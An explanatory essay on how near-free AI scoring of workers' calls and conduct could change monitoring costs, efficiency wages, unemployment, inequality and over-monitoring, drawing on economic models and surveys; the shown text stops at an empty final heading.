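# Economic consequences of near-free AI monitoring of workers

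## What does it cost to monitor a worker, and what does AI change?

Employee monitoring means collecting and judging information about what workers do, not just measuring what they produce. Examples include a foreman walking a factory floor and a camera recording a delivery driver. Monitoring has always cost money, mostly in wages for the people who do it. Economists use that cost to explain why some employers pay more than they seem to need to, why some jobs pay by the piece and others by the hour, and why some truck drivers own their trucks. AI systems can now transcribe, read and score work that once required a supervisor's attention. If monitoring becomes nearly free, these pay and ownership arrangements may change too.

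An employer can use a call centre's phone system to see how many calls an agent took and how long they lasted, but not whether the agent checked each caller's identity, listened properly, or transferred a call to get rid of an awkward customer. Doing the job well takes patience, which is tiring. Economists use the word *effort* for whatever the employer wants and the worker finds burdensome to supply, and they write its cost to the worker in money as *e*. If the agent would want $2 an hour more to do the job properly than to coast through it, *e* is $2 an hour. *Moral hazard* is the problem that the agent may act differently when the employer cannot see or prove what happened on the call.

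Now suppose the agent could get the equivalent of $17 an hour by leaving, whether from another job, unemployment income or free time. This is the agent's *outside option*. The call-centre job is then worth taking and doing properly at $19 an hour, which covers the $17 plus $2 for the effort. If the job pays $20, the extra dollar is a *rent*, the part of pay above what makes the job worth taking. The agent would lose that rent by losing the job.

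Employers also need proof of how well someone works. A supervisor may be fairly sure that an agent is careless and still have no evidence to show a grievance panel or a court. Effort is *contractible* only when the employer can observe it and prove it well enough to write it into a contract and pay for it. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) describes how a trucking company used to know whether a truck had arrived on time but little else about the trip. A driver might prefer to speed and then take a longer break, which would get the truck there on time but wear it out faster than steady, moderate driving.

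### Capturing, judging and acting

The cost of monitoring has three parts. A person or machine must capture the data, and people must then judge what the data mean and act on that judgement by coaching the worker, paying a bonus or dismissing them.

Sensors cut the cost of recording what workers do long before AI. In 1992, according to Baker and Hubbard, a trip recorder for a truck cost about $500. It logged speed, acceleration, fuel use and when the engine was on, and the driver handed over a chart, floppy disk or cartridge on returning to base. A system that also sent the truck's live location to the dispatcher cost $3,000 to $4,000, or about $150 a month to lease. A 1992 dollar is worth more than two of today's. Even at those prices, the devices made it possible to base contracts on how well a driver drove, and this was enough to change who owned the trucks. Since then, ordinary work equipment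 has come to record workers as a by-product. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes how Amazon's warehouses track many workers through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software that the work needs anyway.

A simple rule can compare a speed log with the limit, but someone has to listen to a recorded phone call to judge it, which takes about as long as the call did. Sensors therefore cut monitoring costs mostly in jobs where the thing that mattered was a number. In jobs where it was language, supervisors' time still limited how much could be checked, even though call centres could record every call cheaply. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), a study from Observe.AI, a firm that works on automated call scoring, reports that human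 evaluators typically audit less than 5 percent of calls.

Judging a worker's behavior can also require knowledge that isn't in the data. *Monitoring your teams* (Waller, 2025) quotes the chief people officer of Equiniti, a financial services company, who once found an employee watching four hours of Netflix a night over the company's network. The officer let it go because the employee was away from home at the firm's request. Detecting the streaming cost almost nothing, but deciding that it didn't matter required someone who knew about the trip.

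AI changes this second part. A large language model can check a call transcript for things such as whether the agent greeted the customer, return a yes or no, and draft the coaching notes. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in workers' headsets that tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you", which no restaurant manager could have done at every till.

### The price of scoring every call

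Published prices allow a rough estimate of what it costs to judge all of one agent's work for a year. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Customer Care Centers* (2015), an audit of the US Postal Service's phone lines, reports 16 million calls in a year and about 1,500 agents, or roughly 10,700 calls per agent. This figure is rough because the Postal Service was still bringing the centres in-house during that year. At an assumed six minutes a call, it amounts to 64,200 minutes, or 1,070 hours on the phone, which is plausible for a full-time job.

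The employer first has to turn the year's calls into text, which costs about $289 at the $0.0045 a minute that OpenAI lists for recorded audio on its *GPT Transcribe* product page. Scoring the transcripts costs less. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, measured the cost at the call-software company Dialpad by running 22 AI models on real customer calls and related data. At November 2026 list prices, the models accessed through an outside provider cost between $0.09 and $1.73 per 1,000 requests. If the employer asks ten questions about each call and sends each as a separate request, the year's 107,000 requests would cost $10 to $185. These figures are based on averages over whole transcripts and some much shorter inputs, so the cost for long calls may be higher.

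The total is about $300 to $475 a year, around one percent of the pay of an agent who earns $20 an hour. Using a far stronger model would add only a few hundred dollars. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, scoring would cost about $480 a year and the whole job about $770.

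Estimating the cost of human monitoring for comparison requires some guesses. Practitioners quoted in Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed* put the usual sample at four to eight calls per agent per month. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reports a similar result from an older trade poll, in which two thirds of 115 respondents answered six or fewer. Revocall's *Sampling 3% of Calls* says a reviewer gets through 10 to 20 calls a day. Revocall sells the automated alternative and has reason to make human review look slow, so this figure is only an assumption. The other assumption is that a reviewer costs $200 a day.

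| Method | Calls judged per agent a year | Cost per agent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer, five calls a month | 60 | $600–1,200 |
| Human reviewer, every call | 10,700 | $107,000–214,000 |
| AI, every recorded call, cheaper models | 10,700 | $300–475 |
| AI, every recorded call, GPT-6 Astra | 10,700 | about $770 |

On these assumptions, judging a call costs three or four cents with software and $10 to $20 with a person. Having software judge every call therefore costs less than, or about the same as, having a person judge one in 180. This would still hold if each guess were off by a factor of two.

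Employers who buy a finished product pay more than the raw model price. Pejchinoska (2026), writing for a rival seller, lists Amazon's separate charges as $0.015 a minute for analysing conversations plus $12 per agent per month, or about $1,100 a year for this agent. AWS's own price page, *Amazon Connect Customer*, lists a phone service at $0.038 a minute that includes conversation analytics and agent evaluations, with no separate price for monitoring.

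Coverage affects the chance of catching a worker who shirks, which economists write as *q*. If the agent skips the identity check on one call in twenty, a reviewer who hears five calls that month has a 23 percent chance of hearing at least one call without the check. Software that processes all 890 or so calls will cover all of the roughly 45 that lack it.

### How many employers do this already

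Adoption figures vary so much that a survey's wording matters as much as its result. The widest recent survey of employers comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered *algorithmic management*, which usually means software that uses data about workers to assign, score, discipline or pay them. The OECD's definition also includes tools that only collect the data.

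In an OECD survey, 90 percent of US managers said their firm used at least one of fifteen kinds of tool for managing workers, compared with 79 percent in the four European countries surveyed and 40 percent in Japan. But the tools did not have to involve AI, and they included software that allocates work schedules. In Europe, 67 percent of managers reported tools for monitoring workers and 35 percent reported tools for evaluating them. In Japan, the figures were 32 and 11 percent.

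The most relevant figures for call centres are the shares of firms that monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports shares of 55 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Europe and 8 percent in Japan, although firms in all three places can buy the same software. The interviews took place between June and August 2024, so they are weak evidence of what firms do at 2026 prices.

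The often-repeated claim that a third of UK firms monitor their staff, as in The Guardian's *A third of UK firms using 'bossware' to monitor workers' activity* (2025), rests on a poll of just over 900 managers by the Chartered Management Institute, a British professional body. The third is therefore a share of managers, not firms. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) reports that 36 percent said their organisation monitored on-site workers' online activity, 32 percent said so for hybrid teams and 30 percent for remote staff. The most common practices were old ones: logging when people sign in and out (39 percent), checking browser history (36 percent) and checking email (35 percent). Only 14 percent mentioned recording screens.

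The true share could well be higher. According to ITPro's *The rise of 'bossware' means workers have nowhere to hide from management*, the share of managers who did not know what tracking their employer did was nearly as large as the share who reported monitoring. The figure is harder to call a surge, though. In a 2022 survey by the CIPD, the British body for personnel managers, 28 percent of leaders already said their organisation used software to monitor the productivity of home workers. The two surveys used different questions, but the figures are close.

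Estimates also differ depending on who is surveyed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites 51.3 percent from a Eurobarometer poll and 14.5 percent of firms from a 2024 survey of enterprises. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, surveyed people of working age in all 27 EU states and found digital monitoring common, but mostly of working hours and of entry and exit. Most large economies therefore almost certainly have plenty of digital monitoring, but nobody has yet measured how much of it consists of AI judging the substance of the work.

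### Why the cost does not reach zero

Some of the verdicts the $300 buys are wrong. On yes-or-no questions about service quality and procedure, the best models that Laskar and colleagues tried matched Dialpad's stored answers 86 to 88 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes in the stored answers, since nobody documented how they were produced. If the software errs on 13 percent of calls, whether or not the agent skipped a step, then over a year it would correctly flag about 465 skipped checks for the agent who skips one identity check in twenty. It would also flag about 1,320 calls on which that agent did everything right. Having a person check all of those flags, at $10 to $20 each, would cost $18,000 to $36,000, far more than the scoring did.

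An employer can avoid most of that cost by looking at each agent's total flags instead of single calls. In a month, the agent who skips checks collects about 149 flags and a careful colleague about 116, a gap too wide to be luck. The total is therefore good evidence about the agent, even though each flag is poor evidence about its call. But this works only if the errors fall on everyone alike, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that verdicts also flip when details such as the agent's name change. The employer is also in the same position as the supervisor with a hunch, fairly sure but without proof for any particular day, so cheap scoring lets employers observe effort before it lets them write contracts that depend on it.

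Because scores affect pay and promotion, agents have good reason to contest them, and someone has to hear the complaints and explain the scores. Among managers in the OECD survey who used such tools, 28 percent worried that it was unclear who would answer for a wrong decision, and 27 percent that they could not follow the software's logic. Firms seem more cautious where the stakes are highest. Across the six countries, 23 percent used tools to reward good performance and 14 percent to sanction poor performance.

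Acting on a verdict also takes managers' time, whether to coach the agent or to hire and train a replacement. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, told Knowable Magazine, in the article that Scientific American republished, that many workplaces collect monitoring data only because they have the technology, and end up with "terabytes of data on a drive somewhere" and no plan for using it. For those firms, only the cost of capture fell. Even so, in every country in the OECD survey, firms that had adopted no tools most often gave high cost as the reason.

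Legal compliance adds to the cost of monitoring. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* describes what EU employers must do whatever the software costs: protect workers' personal data, provide safeguards for automated decisions, give workers' representatives a say when the organisation of work changes, and assess risks to health, including psychological ones. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so employers will usually need to involve a human when they use a score to decide whether someone keeps their job. Much of the compliance work is the same whether the software scores a hundred workers or ten thousand, so the cost per worker is lowest for the largest employers.

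## How does easier detection of shirking change wages and unemployment?

Replacing a human reviewer with software that scores every call means that a call-centre agent who skips identity checks is caught on almost any working day instead of about three times a year. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how the rate of detection affects wages and unemployment. In their model, dismissal is no punishment if a worker can walk into an equally good job the next day, so each employer tries to pay more than workers could get elsewhere. This higher wage is called an *efficiency wage*. When all employers pay one, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a punishment.

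### The wage that prevents shirking

In the model, a worker either does the job properly, which takes effort *e*, or shirks, which takes no effort and produces nothing. Employers catch shirkers at a rate of *q* a year and fire them, so shirking lasts 1/*q* years on average. Jobs also end for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as a move to another city, at a rate of *b* a year. Unemployed people receive an income *w̄* and find work at a rate of *a* a year. Workers discount the future at a yearly rate *r*.

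Let *J* be the value to a worker of having the job and doing it properly, *S* the value of having it and shirking, and *N* the value of having no job. Each value, multiplied by *r*, equals the income it brings plus or minus the expected change when the worker's situation changes:

- Working: rJ = w − e − b(J − N)
- Shirking: rS = w − (b + q)(S − N)
- Unemployed: rN = w̄ + a(J − N)

Workers will do the job properly if *J* is at least as large as *S*. An employer has no reason to pay more than this takes, so the two are equal. Subtracting the shirking equation from the working one then leaves

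J − N = e/q.

The left side is what a worker loses by getting fired. It must be at least as large as the right side, which is the cost of effort a shirker can expect to save before the employer notices, after 1/*q* years on average.

Subtracting the unemployed equation from the working one, and putting e/q in place of J − N, gives w = w̄ + e + (e/q)(a + b + r). When unemployment is steady, as many people find jobs as lose them, so a·u = b(1 − u), where *u* is the unemployment rate. That makes a + b equal to b/u, and the *no-shirking condition* becomes

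w = w̄ + e + (e/q)(b/u + r).

Suppose that unemployed people get the equivalent of $10 an hour, effort costs workers the equivalent of $5 an hour, one job in five ends each year, unemployment is 5 percent and the discount rate is 5 percent. Nobody would do the job properly for less than $15 an hour. To deter shirking, employers must also pay a premium of $20.25 an hour if they catch a shirker once a year on average, $6.75 if they do so three times a year, as the human reviewer does, $1.69 if they do so once a month (*q* = 12) and 8 cents if they do so every working day (*q* = 250).

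The premiums at low detection rates are so large because, with these figures, a fired worker finds another job in a little over three months. Such a short spell of unemployment deters shirking only if the job pays far more than unemployment does. The premium is also higher where turnover is high, because workers who expect to leave soon anyway have less to lose from being fired.

### Letting unemployment adjust

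Those figures are for an unemployment rate of 5 percent, but the rate would fall because employers will want more workers at $16.69 than at $35.25. As unemployment falls, fired workers find new jobs sooner, and the wage needed to prevent shirking goes back up. The final wage and unemployment rate depend on how many more workers firms want when the wage drops.

If firms will hire any number of people at $25 an hour, the wage stays at $25 and unemployment falls from 10.3 percent when *q* is 1 to 0.8 percent when *q* is 12. If instead a 1 percent fall in the wage raises the number of workers firms want by only half a percent, better detection lowers both unemployment and the wage from the same starting point.

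| Catches a year (*q*) | Wage if unemployment stayed at 5% | Unemployment if firms hire any number at $25 | Wage and unemployment if labour demand is less elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.25 | 10.3% | $25.00, 10.3% |
| 12 | $16.69 | 0.8% | $20.74, 1.5% |
| 250 | $15.08 | 0.04% | $20.17, 0.08% |
| Instant detection | $15.00 | 0% | $20.13, 0% |

With instant detection, the wage settles at $25 or $20.13, depending on labour demand, well above the $15 that workers would accept. Each figure is the competitive wage, meaning what one more worker adds to a firm's output when everyone has a job. Lecture slides from Reed College show this limit as a backward L: the no-shirking wage is flat at the worker's minimum until everyone has a job, then rises straight up. Firms' demand for labour crosses it on the vertical part. An employer who offered $15 would lose its staff to another firm that could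 profitably pay more. Perfect monitoring removes the part of pay that deters shirking but leaves competition between employers, so pay would drop towards $15 only if that competition were weak.

Easier detection can still leave workers worse off. After accounting for the cost of effort and periods of unemployment, a job in the baseline case is equivalent to a steady $19.00 an hour. With monthly detection, it is worth $19.92 if firms hire freely at $25, but only $15.65 in the less elastic case. With these figures, instant detection makes employed workers better off only if employment grows by more than about 2.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in the wage.

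A firm that improves its monitoring before its rivals cannot cut pay by much, because its workers' prospects elsewhere still depend on firms that monitor badly. In the example, a firm that goes from catching a shirker once a year to twelve times a year while its rivals do nothing can lower its wage from $25 to $23.85. Even instant detection would only lower it to $23.75. Most of the change in the table comes from all firms improving at once, which affects unemployment. Comparing wages at firms with good and bad monitoring would capture the $1.15 difference but miss this larger, market-wide effect.

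The unemployment figures are not forecasts, because the model leaves out the time that people and firms spend looking for each other. At 0.8 percent unemployment, for example, a fired worker would need to find a new job in about 15 days. Shapiro and Stiglitz wrote that the mechanism they describe is "not the only or even the most important source" of unemployment in practice, though they thought it significant in lower-paid, lower-skilled manual jobs. They also assume that workers are identical, so that a dismissal carries no stigma. Where dismissal does carry a stigma, fear for their reputation already discourages workers from shirking, so the wage premium is smaller and better monitoring has less of it to remove.

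### When workers can choose how hard to work

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that workers choose between one fixed level of effort and none, and they say in a footnote that letting effort vary would not change their qualitative results. That is true when all workers are alike. In *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, Skott and Guy (2007) let effort vary and split the workforce into two groups, and some of their results are the opposite of Shapiro and Stiglitz's.

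*Power* here means a worker's ability to affect the employer's results through choices the employer cannot easily check. A technology is *power-biased* if it reduces this ability for some workers more than for others. In the model, two groups of workers are identical except that employers become better at monitoring one of them, the "low-power" group, which represents low-skill workers. Each worker weighs the burden of effort against the risk of losing the job, and better monitoring makes that risk depend more on how hard the worker works.

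The employer picks the wage that buys effort most cheaply, which is the point where paying 1 percent more gets exactly 1 percent more effort. Skott and Guy assume that the burden of effort rises with its fifth power, and the solution is then a wage 25 percent above *h*, the value of the worker's outside option:

w = 1.25h.

Monitoring doesn't appear in this equation. It appears in the one for effort, where *μ* stands for how well the employer can monitor:

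e = [ (μ / (μ + 5)) × (h / 4) ]^(1/5).

If *μ* rises from 0.1 to 1 and *h* stays the same, effort rises by about half. In this model, better monitoring first makes people work harder, whereas in Shapiro and Stiglitz's it first makes them cheaper to employ. Wages in this model change only afterwards, when the extra effort changes how many workers firms want, which in turn changes workers' outside option.

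Whether firms then want more or fewer low-power workers depends on how easily the two groups can replace each other, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose every low-power worker supplies 1 percent more effort. Each hour of their time is worth more because they get more done in it. But the firm also has more of this kind of work, and each unit is worth less if it can't easily replace the other group's work. In Skott and Guy's production function, the wage that firms will pay for the same number of low-power workers changes by 1 − s/σ percent, where *s* is the other group's share of total pay and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. The wage falls if *σ* is smaller than *s*, which is the assumption that reverses the result. For example, if warehouse pickers pack twice as fast but the firm has no more orders to pack, it will need fewer of them.

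The two groups start with equal pay, so the break-even elasticity is about 0.5. Skott and Guy's simulations show the same pattern. The longer version, *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality* (Guy and Skott, 2005), adds the case with an elasticity of 0.2. The table shows the effect of raising *μ* from 0.1 to 1 for the low-power group only, with wages in multiples of the unemployment benefit.

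| Elasticity of substitution | Low-power effort | Low-power wage | Low-power unemployment | High-power wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% | 4.45 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% | 5.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% | 6.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 3.24 | 21% | 7.71 |
| 0.09 | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% | 8.11 |

In every case, low-power workers work harder and end up earning less than the other group. When the elasticity is 1, they are still better off than before, even counting the extra effort, because both their pay and their chances of finding work improve. When the elasticity is 0.09, they work about a third harder for 43 percent less pay, and more of them are unemployed.

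Only the direction of these changes is informative, since the starting unemployment rate of 21 percent is far from normal. Skott and Guy also have only indirect evidence for low elasticities. They know of no estimates for groups that differ in workplace power, so they rely on estimates for groups that differ in skill, which Card, Kramarz and Lemieux found to be very low. Their preferred comparison uses an elasticity of 0.5 and a smaller improvement in monitoring, from 0.5 to 1. Low-power workers' effort then rises by about 10 percent and their relative wage falls by about 12 percent. This roughly matches what happened in the United States and Britain between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, when pay became more unequal and work more intense. The usual explanation, that new technology raised the demand for skill, accounts for the change in pay but not for the harder work. Skott and Guy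 do not claim that monitoring explains all of it.

In Guy and Skott's 2007 model, the low-power group loses because employers get better at monitoring it but not the other group. If monitoring improves equally for both, the balance between the two kinds of work stays the same and the elasticity of substitution has no effect. In their simulations, when *μ* is 0.5 for everyone instead of 0.1, both groups' wages rise from 4.45 to 6.53 and unemployment falls from 21 to 18 percent. AI could spread monitoring more evenly than earlier devices did, because software that judges language can score a lawyer's emails as well as a cashier's greetings. It could also make monitoring less even if managers decide who gets scored and leave themselves out. When Guy and Skott tighten monitoring of one group and loosen it for the other, the closely watched workers lose a little even with an elasticity of 1.

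Guy and Skott also show that employers can profit from monitoring technology that lowers productivity. In one example with a single type of worker, a new technology improves monitoring but cuts productivity by a quarter. Profits still rise, from 1.40 to 1.54, because wages fall from 4.91 to 4.12 and people work harder.

Other economists have linked monitoring to the falling share of income that goes to workers. In *Declining labor shares and bargaining power*, Bental and Demougin (2010) build a model in which better monitoring goes with a smaller labour share and lower pay per unit of effective labour, both of which most rich countries had seen. When asked whether monitoring could have caused the decline in American workers' rents that they had documented, Anna Stansbury and Larry Summers said it was possible. They expected monitoring to widen pay differences within firms and, under certain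 conditions, to lower wages across the board. Neither pair measured how much of these declines, if any, monitoring caused.

### Could a deposit do the same job?

All of this assumes that employers must pay higher wages to make workers fear dismissal. In the example with one catch a year, losing the job must cost the worker about $10,000 ($5 an hour for 2,000 hours). Instead of raising wages, the employer could ask each new hire for a *bond*, a $10,000 deposit that the worker forfeits if caught shirking. Unemployed people would be willing to put up a bond to get a job, so wages could fall until nobody was left queuing for work. The economist Lorne Carmichael raised this objection in 1985. If bonds already deter shirking, wages contain no premium for AI to remove, and cheaper monitoring would reduce employers' supervision costs without changing pay.

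Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) worked out what this reasoning implies in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. A worker who faces a bond *B* will do the job properly if the chance of detection, *q*, times *B* is at least the cost of effort, *e*, so the bond needs to be *e/q*, the same stake as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. Because monitoring costs the firm money and a bigger bond doesn't, the firm should spend nothing on monitoring, rely on catching shirking by accident, and make the bond enormous. If a month of effort costs a worker $800 and the chance of detection is one in a hundred, the bond should be $80,000.

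Firms monitor workers much more than they would need to if they relied on severe penalties. Dickens and colleagues counted about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming as supervisors or inspectors in 1983. They cite Bank of America, which in 1985 used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division, or nearly $290 per employee. Many firms check every expense claim when they could check a few and punish cheats severely. The puzzle is what stops them from using large penalties.

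Lack of cash partly explains why firms rarely require workers to post bonds, since most workers could not raise $80,000. But if that were the only reason, firms would take whatever workers did have, and up-front payments of any size are rare. Shapiro and Stiglitz thought the more fundamental problem was that employers might be dishonest. An employer holding a bond gains by accusing the worker of shirking, and a court can't easily tell who is right. Dickens and colleagues point out that giving forfeited bonds to charity doesn't solve this, because the employer can still threaten to forfeit the money unless the worker accepts worse conditions. But they doubt that dishonesty is what stops most firms from requiring bonds. If it were, large firms with reputations to protect should find it easiest to collect bonds and so should pay less, but they pay more.

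Dickens and colleagues put more weight on law and morale. American and English courts refuse to enforce contract penalties larger than the harm done, but they treat firing a shirker as an ordinary business decision. Honest workers also take a large bond as a sign that the firm distrusts them, and people who think a punishment is unfair may work less or refuse to enforce it. Dickens and colleagues suspect that this last problem matters most. The same problem helps explain why employers leave workers with a rent when they could charge for the job up front. A firm that extracts everything it can from new hires may find it harder to recruit and get less loyalty.

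The law has recently moved further against taking money from workers. In contracts signed since January 2026, California restricts "stay-or-pay" terms, which make workers owe their employer money if they leave early (WilmerHale, *It's a TRAP!*, 2026). New York passed a similar law, then delayed it for a year (Morrison Cohen, *The End of Stay-or-Pay Provisions*). These terms punish quitting, not shirking, so they only partly resemble the bonds in the models. But they show that some employers will put workers in their debt when the law allows it.

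An employer can also create a bond by deferring pay, giving new workers less than they produce and experienced workers more, so that anyone fired early forfeits the higher pay. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, compare this to a trust fund that starts empty and that the worker loses on dismissal. If the employer holds back $2 an hour, a full-time worker needs two and a half years to build up a $10,000 stake, and until then has too little to lose. Akerlof and Katz find that in a range of cases, paying a premium from the start is cheaper than tolerating early shirking. But deferred pay alone may be enough when workers become more productive simply by staying in the job, whether or not they try.

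The premium can also arise without the simple contract that Shapiro and Stiglitz chose, contrary to another of Carmichael's complaints. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) worked out every pattern of pay and performance that a firm and a worker could sustain without a court. Shapiro and Stiglitz's outcome is one of several, so theory alone can't determine how large the premium is. Bonds, reputation and deferred pay have probably made it smaller than the no-shirking condition suggests, but actual bonds are rare, so these arrangements are unlikely to have removed it.

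Near-free monitoring would make the choice between these methods matter much less. If it caught a shirker once every working day, the amount a worker must stand to lose would fall from $10,000 to $40. An employer could create that stake by paying a premium of a few cents an hour or by holding back $2 an hour for 20 hours. AI may also make bonds and fines easier to defend, because a court could check a recorded and scored call when the employer alleges shirking. It would do less to reduce workers' resentment. Dickens and colleagues noted that workers in the 1980s objected to computer monitoring so strongly that some members of Congress tried to restrict it.

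## Do firms monitor more than is good for society as a whole?

Shapiro and Stiglitz take the detection rate as given, but employers choose how many supervisors to hire and how much software to buy. In *The labor market and corporate structure*, Acemoglu and Newman (2002) modelled that choice and found that firms always spend more on monitoring than would maximise *total surplus*, the value of everything produced minus the real costs of producing it, regardless of who receives it. Acemoglu (2021) applied the model to AI in *Harms of AI*, but wrote that there was not yet conclusive evidence that the harms he described were imminent or substantial.

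### Why the last dollar of monitoring is wasted

The model covers a single period. For each worker, a firm picks a wage *w* and an amount of monitoring *m*, such as hours of a supervisor's time. Each unit of monitoring costs *C*. More monitoring raises *q(m)*, the chance of catching a worker who shirks, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. A worker caught shirking gets no pay, which is the harshest penalty the model allows.

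Doing the job properly is worth w − e to the worker. Shirking pays *w* with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise, or (1 − q)w on average. The worker therefore does the job properly if w − e is at least (1 − q)w, which simplifies to

w ≥ e/q(m).

This is a one-period version of the no-shirking condition. The job must also be worth taking, so w − e must be at least *v*, the value of the worker's outside option. We assume for now that *v* is too low for this second condition to matter.

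The firm minimizes the sum of the wage and the monitoring cost, w + Cm, so it buys monitoring until the last dollar spent cuts the wage by exactly a dollar. That dollar pays for a supervisor's time, which could have produced something, while the wage cut only moves a dollar from the worker to the firm. Society therefore loses a dollar of resources and gains nothing. Acemoglu and Newman call monitoring a type of "rent-seeking", meaning that people spend resources on getting a bigger share instead of producing more.

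An example shows the sizes involved. Let q = m/(1 + m), so that one unit of monitoring catches half of all shirkers and ten units catch 91 percent. This formula and the dollar amounts below are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. The firm's cost per worker is then e + e/m + Cm, which is lowest when m = √(e/C). The firm pays

w = e + √(eC)

and also spends √(eC) on monitoring. If effort costs the worker $10 an hour and a unit of monitoring costs $10, the firm buys one unit, pays $20 and spends $10 on monitoring. With 10 percent less monitoring, it would have to pay $21.11 and would spend $9. The worker would gain $1.11, the firm would lose 11 cents, and $1 of resources would be free for something else.

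The worker would be willing to pay the firm 11 cents to make that change. But a payment that the worker loses whether or not they are caught shirking amounts to a small bond, and Acemoglu and Newman assume that workers can't post bonds. Under that assumption, no change can make workers better off without making owners worse off. "Too much monitoring" here means more than the amount that maximizes total surplus, and reducing it leaves firms worse off.

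Acemoglu and Newman propose taxing profits to subsidise wages. The subsidy has to go only to workers whom the firm has not caught shirking, because paying it to everyone would leave the temptation to shirk unchanged. In their model, increasing the tax and subsidy raises total surplus until profits reach zero. The policy works that well partly because the number of firms is fixed, so the tax can't discourage anyone from starting one.

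### Cheaper monitoring and newly possible monitoring

If the price of monitoring now falls from $10 to 10 cents a unit, the firm buys ten units instead of one. The wage falls from $20 to $11 and monitoring spending falls from $10 to $1, so the firm gains $18 per worker. Half of that gain comes out of the worker's pay, and the other half is saved resources. Total surplus therefore rises by $9, even though the firm still monitors more than is best for society at the new price.

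Acemoglu's application to AI assumes instead that AI lifts a cap on how much firms can monitor. Suppose a unit of monitoring costs 40 cents with or without AI, but without AI a firm can buy only one unit per worker and pays a wage of $20. Once AI removes the cap, the firm buys five units for $2 and cuts the wage to $12. The firm gains $6.40 and the worker loses $8. If employment stays the same, total surplus falls by $1.60 per worker, because the worker was already doing the job properly and the extra monitoring only allows the firm to pay less.

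| What changes | Wage | Monitoring spending | Firm gains | Worker loses | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls from $10 to $0.10 | $20 → $11 | $10 → $1 | $18.00 | $9.00 | +$9.00 |
| Cap of one unit goes, price $0.40 | $20 → $12 | $0.40 → $2 | $6.40 | $8.00 | −$1.60 |
| Cap of one unit goes, price $0.001 | $20 → $10.10 | $0.001 → $0.10 | $9.80 | $9.90 | −$0.10 |
| Price falls from $10 to $0.10, worker could get $5 elsewhere | $20 → $15 | $10 → $0.20 | $14.80 | $5.00 | +$9.80 |
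| Cap of one unit goes, price $0.40, worker could get $5 elsewhere | $20 → $15 | $0.40 → $0.80 | $4.60 | $5.00 | −$0.40 |

Cheaper monitoring and newly possible monitoring both cut workers' pay, but in these examples only the newly possible kind makes society poorer, because it leads firms to spend more on monitoring than before.

Call scoring looks more like a fall in the price of existing monitoring than a new kind of monitoring. Call centres could have paid people to review every call but chose to sample a few, so replacing those reviewers with less expensive software saves resources. Burger King's headset chatbot is closer to newly possible monitoring, because nobody was counting each cashier's "please" and "thank you" before. All of the spending on it is new, so it adds to total surplus only if it changes how cashiers behave and customers value the change.

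The third row of the table matters most if monitoring becomes nearly free. At a tenth of a cent a unit, lifting the cap wastes only 10 cents per worker but moves about $9.80 from the worker to the firm. The software in the call-centre example costs 15 to 39 cents per agent per hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year, so it can waste at most that much. When monitoring is nearly free, the loss of total surplus that worries Acemoglu is therefore small, and the remaining question is mostly who gets the money.

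### When the outside option sets the wage

In the last two rows of the table, the worker could get the equivalent of $5 an hour elsewhere without the effort, so nobody takes the job for less than $15. This minimum starts to matter when the price of monitoring falls to $2.50 a unit. Below that price, the firm would like to pay less than $15 but can't, so it pays $15 and buys two units of monitoring, just enough to deter shirking at that wage. If the price falls further, the wage and the amount of monitoring stay the same, so the drop saves resources without making the worker worse off.

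The worker's outside option therefore determines the wage when monitoring is cheap. As the monitoring cost *C* approaches zero, the wage needed to deter shirking falls toward the cost of effort, and a worker with any alternative will demand more than that.

In Acemoglu and Newman's model, the value of a worker's alternative to the job depends on how many jobs there are. If there are more workers than jobs, firms pay the wage that minimises the combined cost of pay and monitoring. The unemployed would accept less, but a firm that paid less would have to spend more on monitoring than it saved in wages. If workers are scarce, firms compete for them, and the wage rises until the cost of pay and monitoring per worker equals what one more worker produces. Workers then have more to lose, so firms monitor them less.

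A tight labour market also reduces monitoring by making supervisors more expensive. Acemoglu and Newman show that this is the only reason it reduces monitoring when workers who are caught lose their jobs but keep the pay they have already earned. The price of software does not rise with local wages in the same way, so employers who rely on it would have less reason to reduce monitoring when workers are scarce.

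### What the model leaves out

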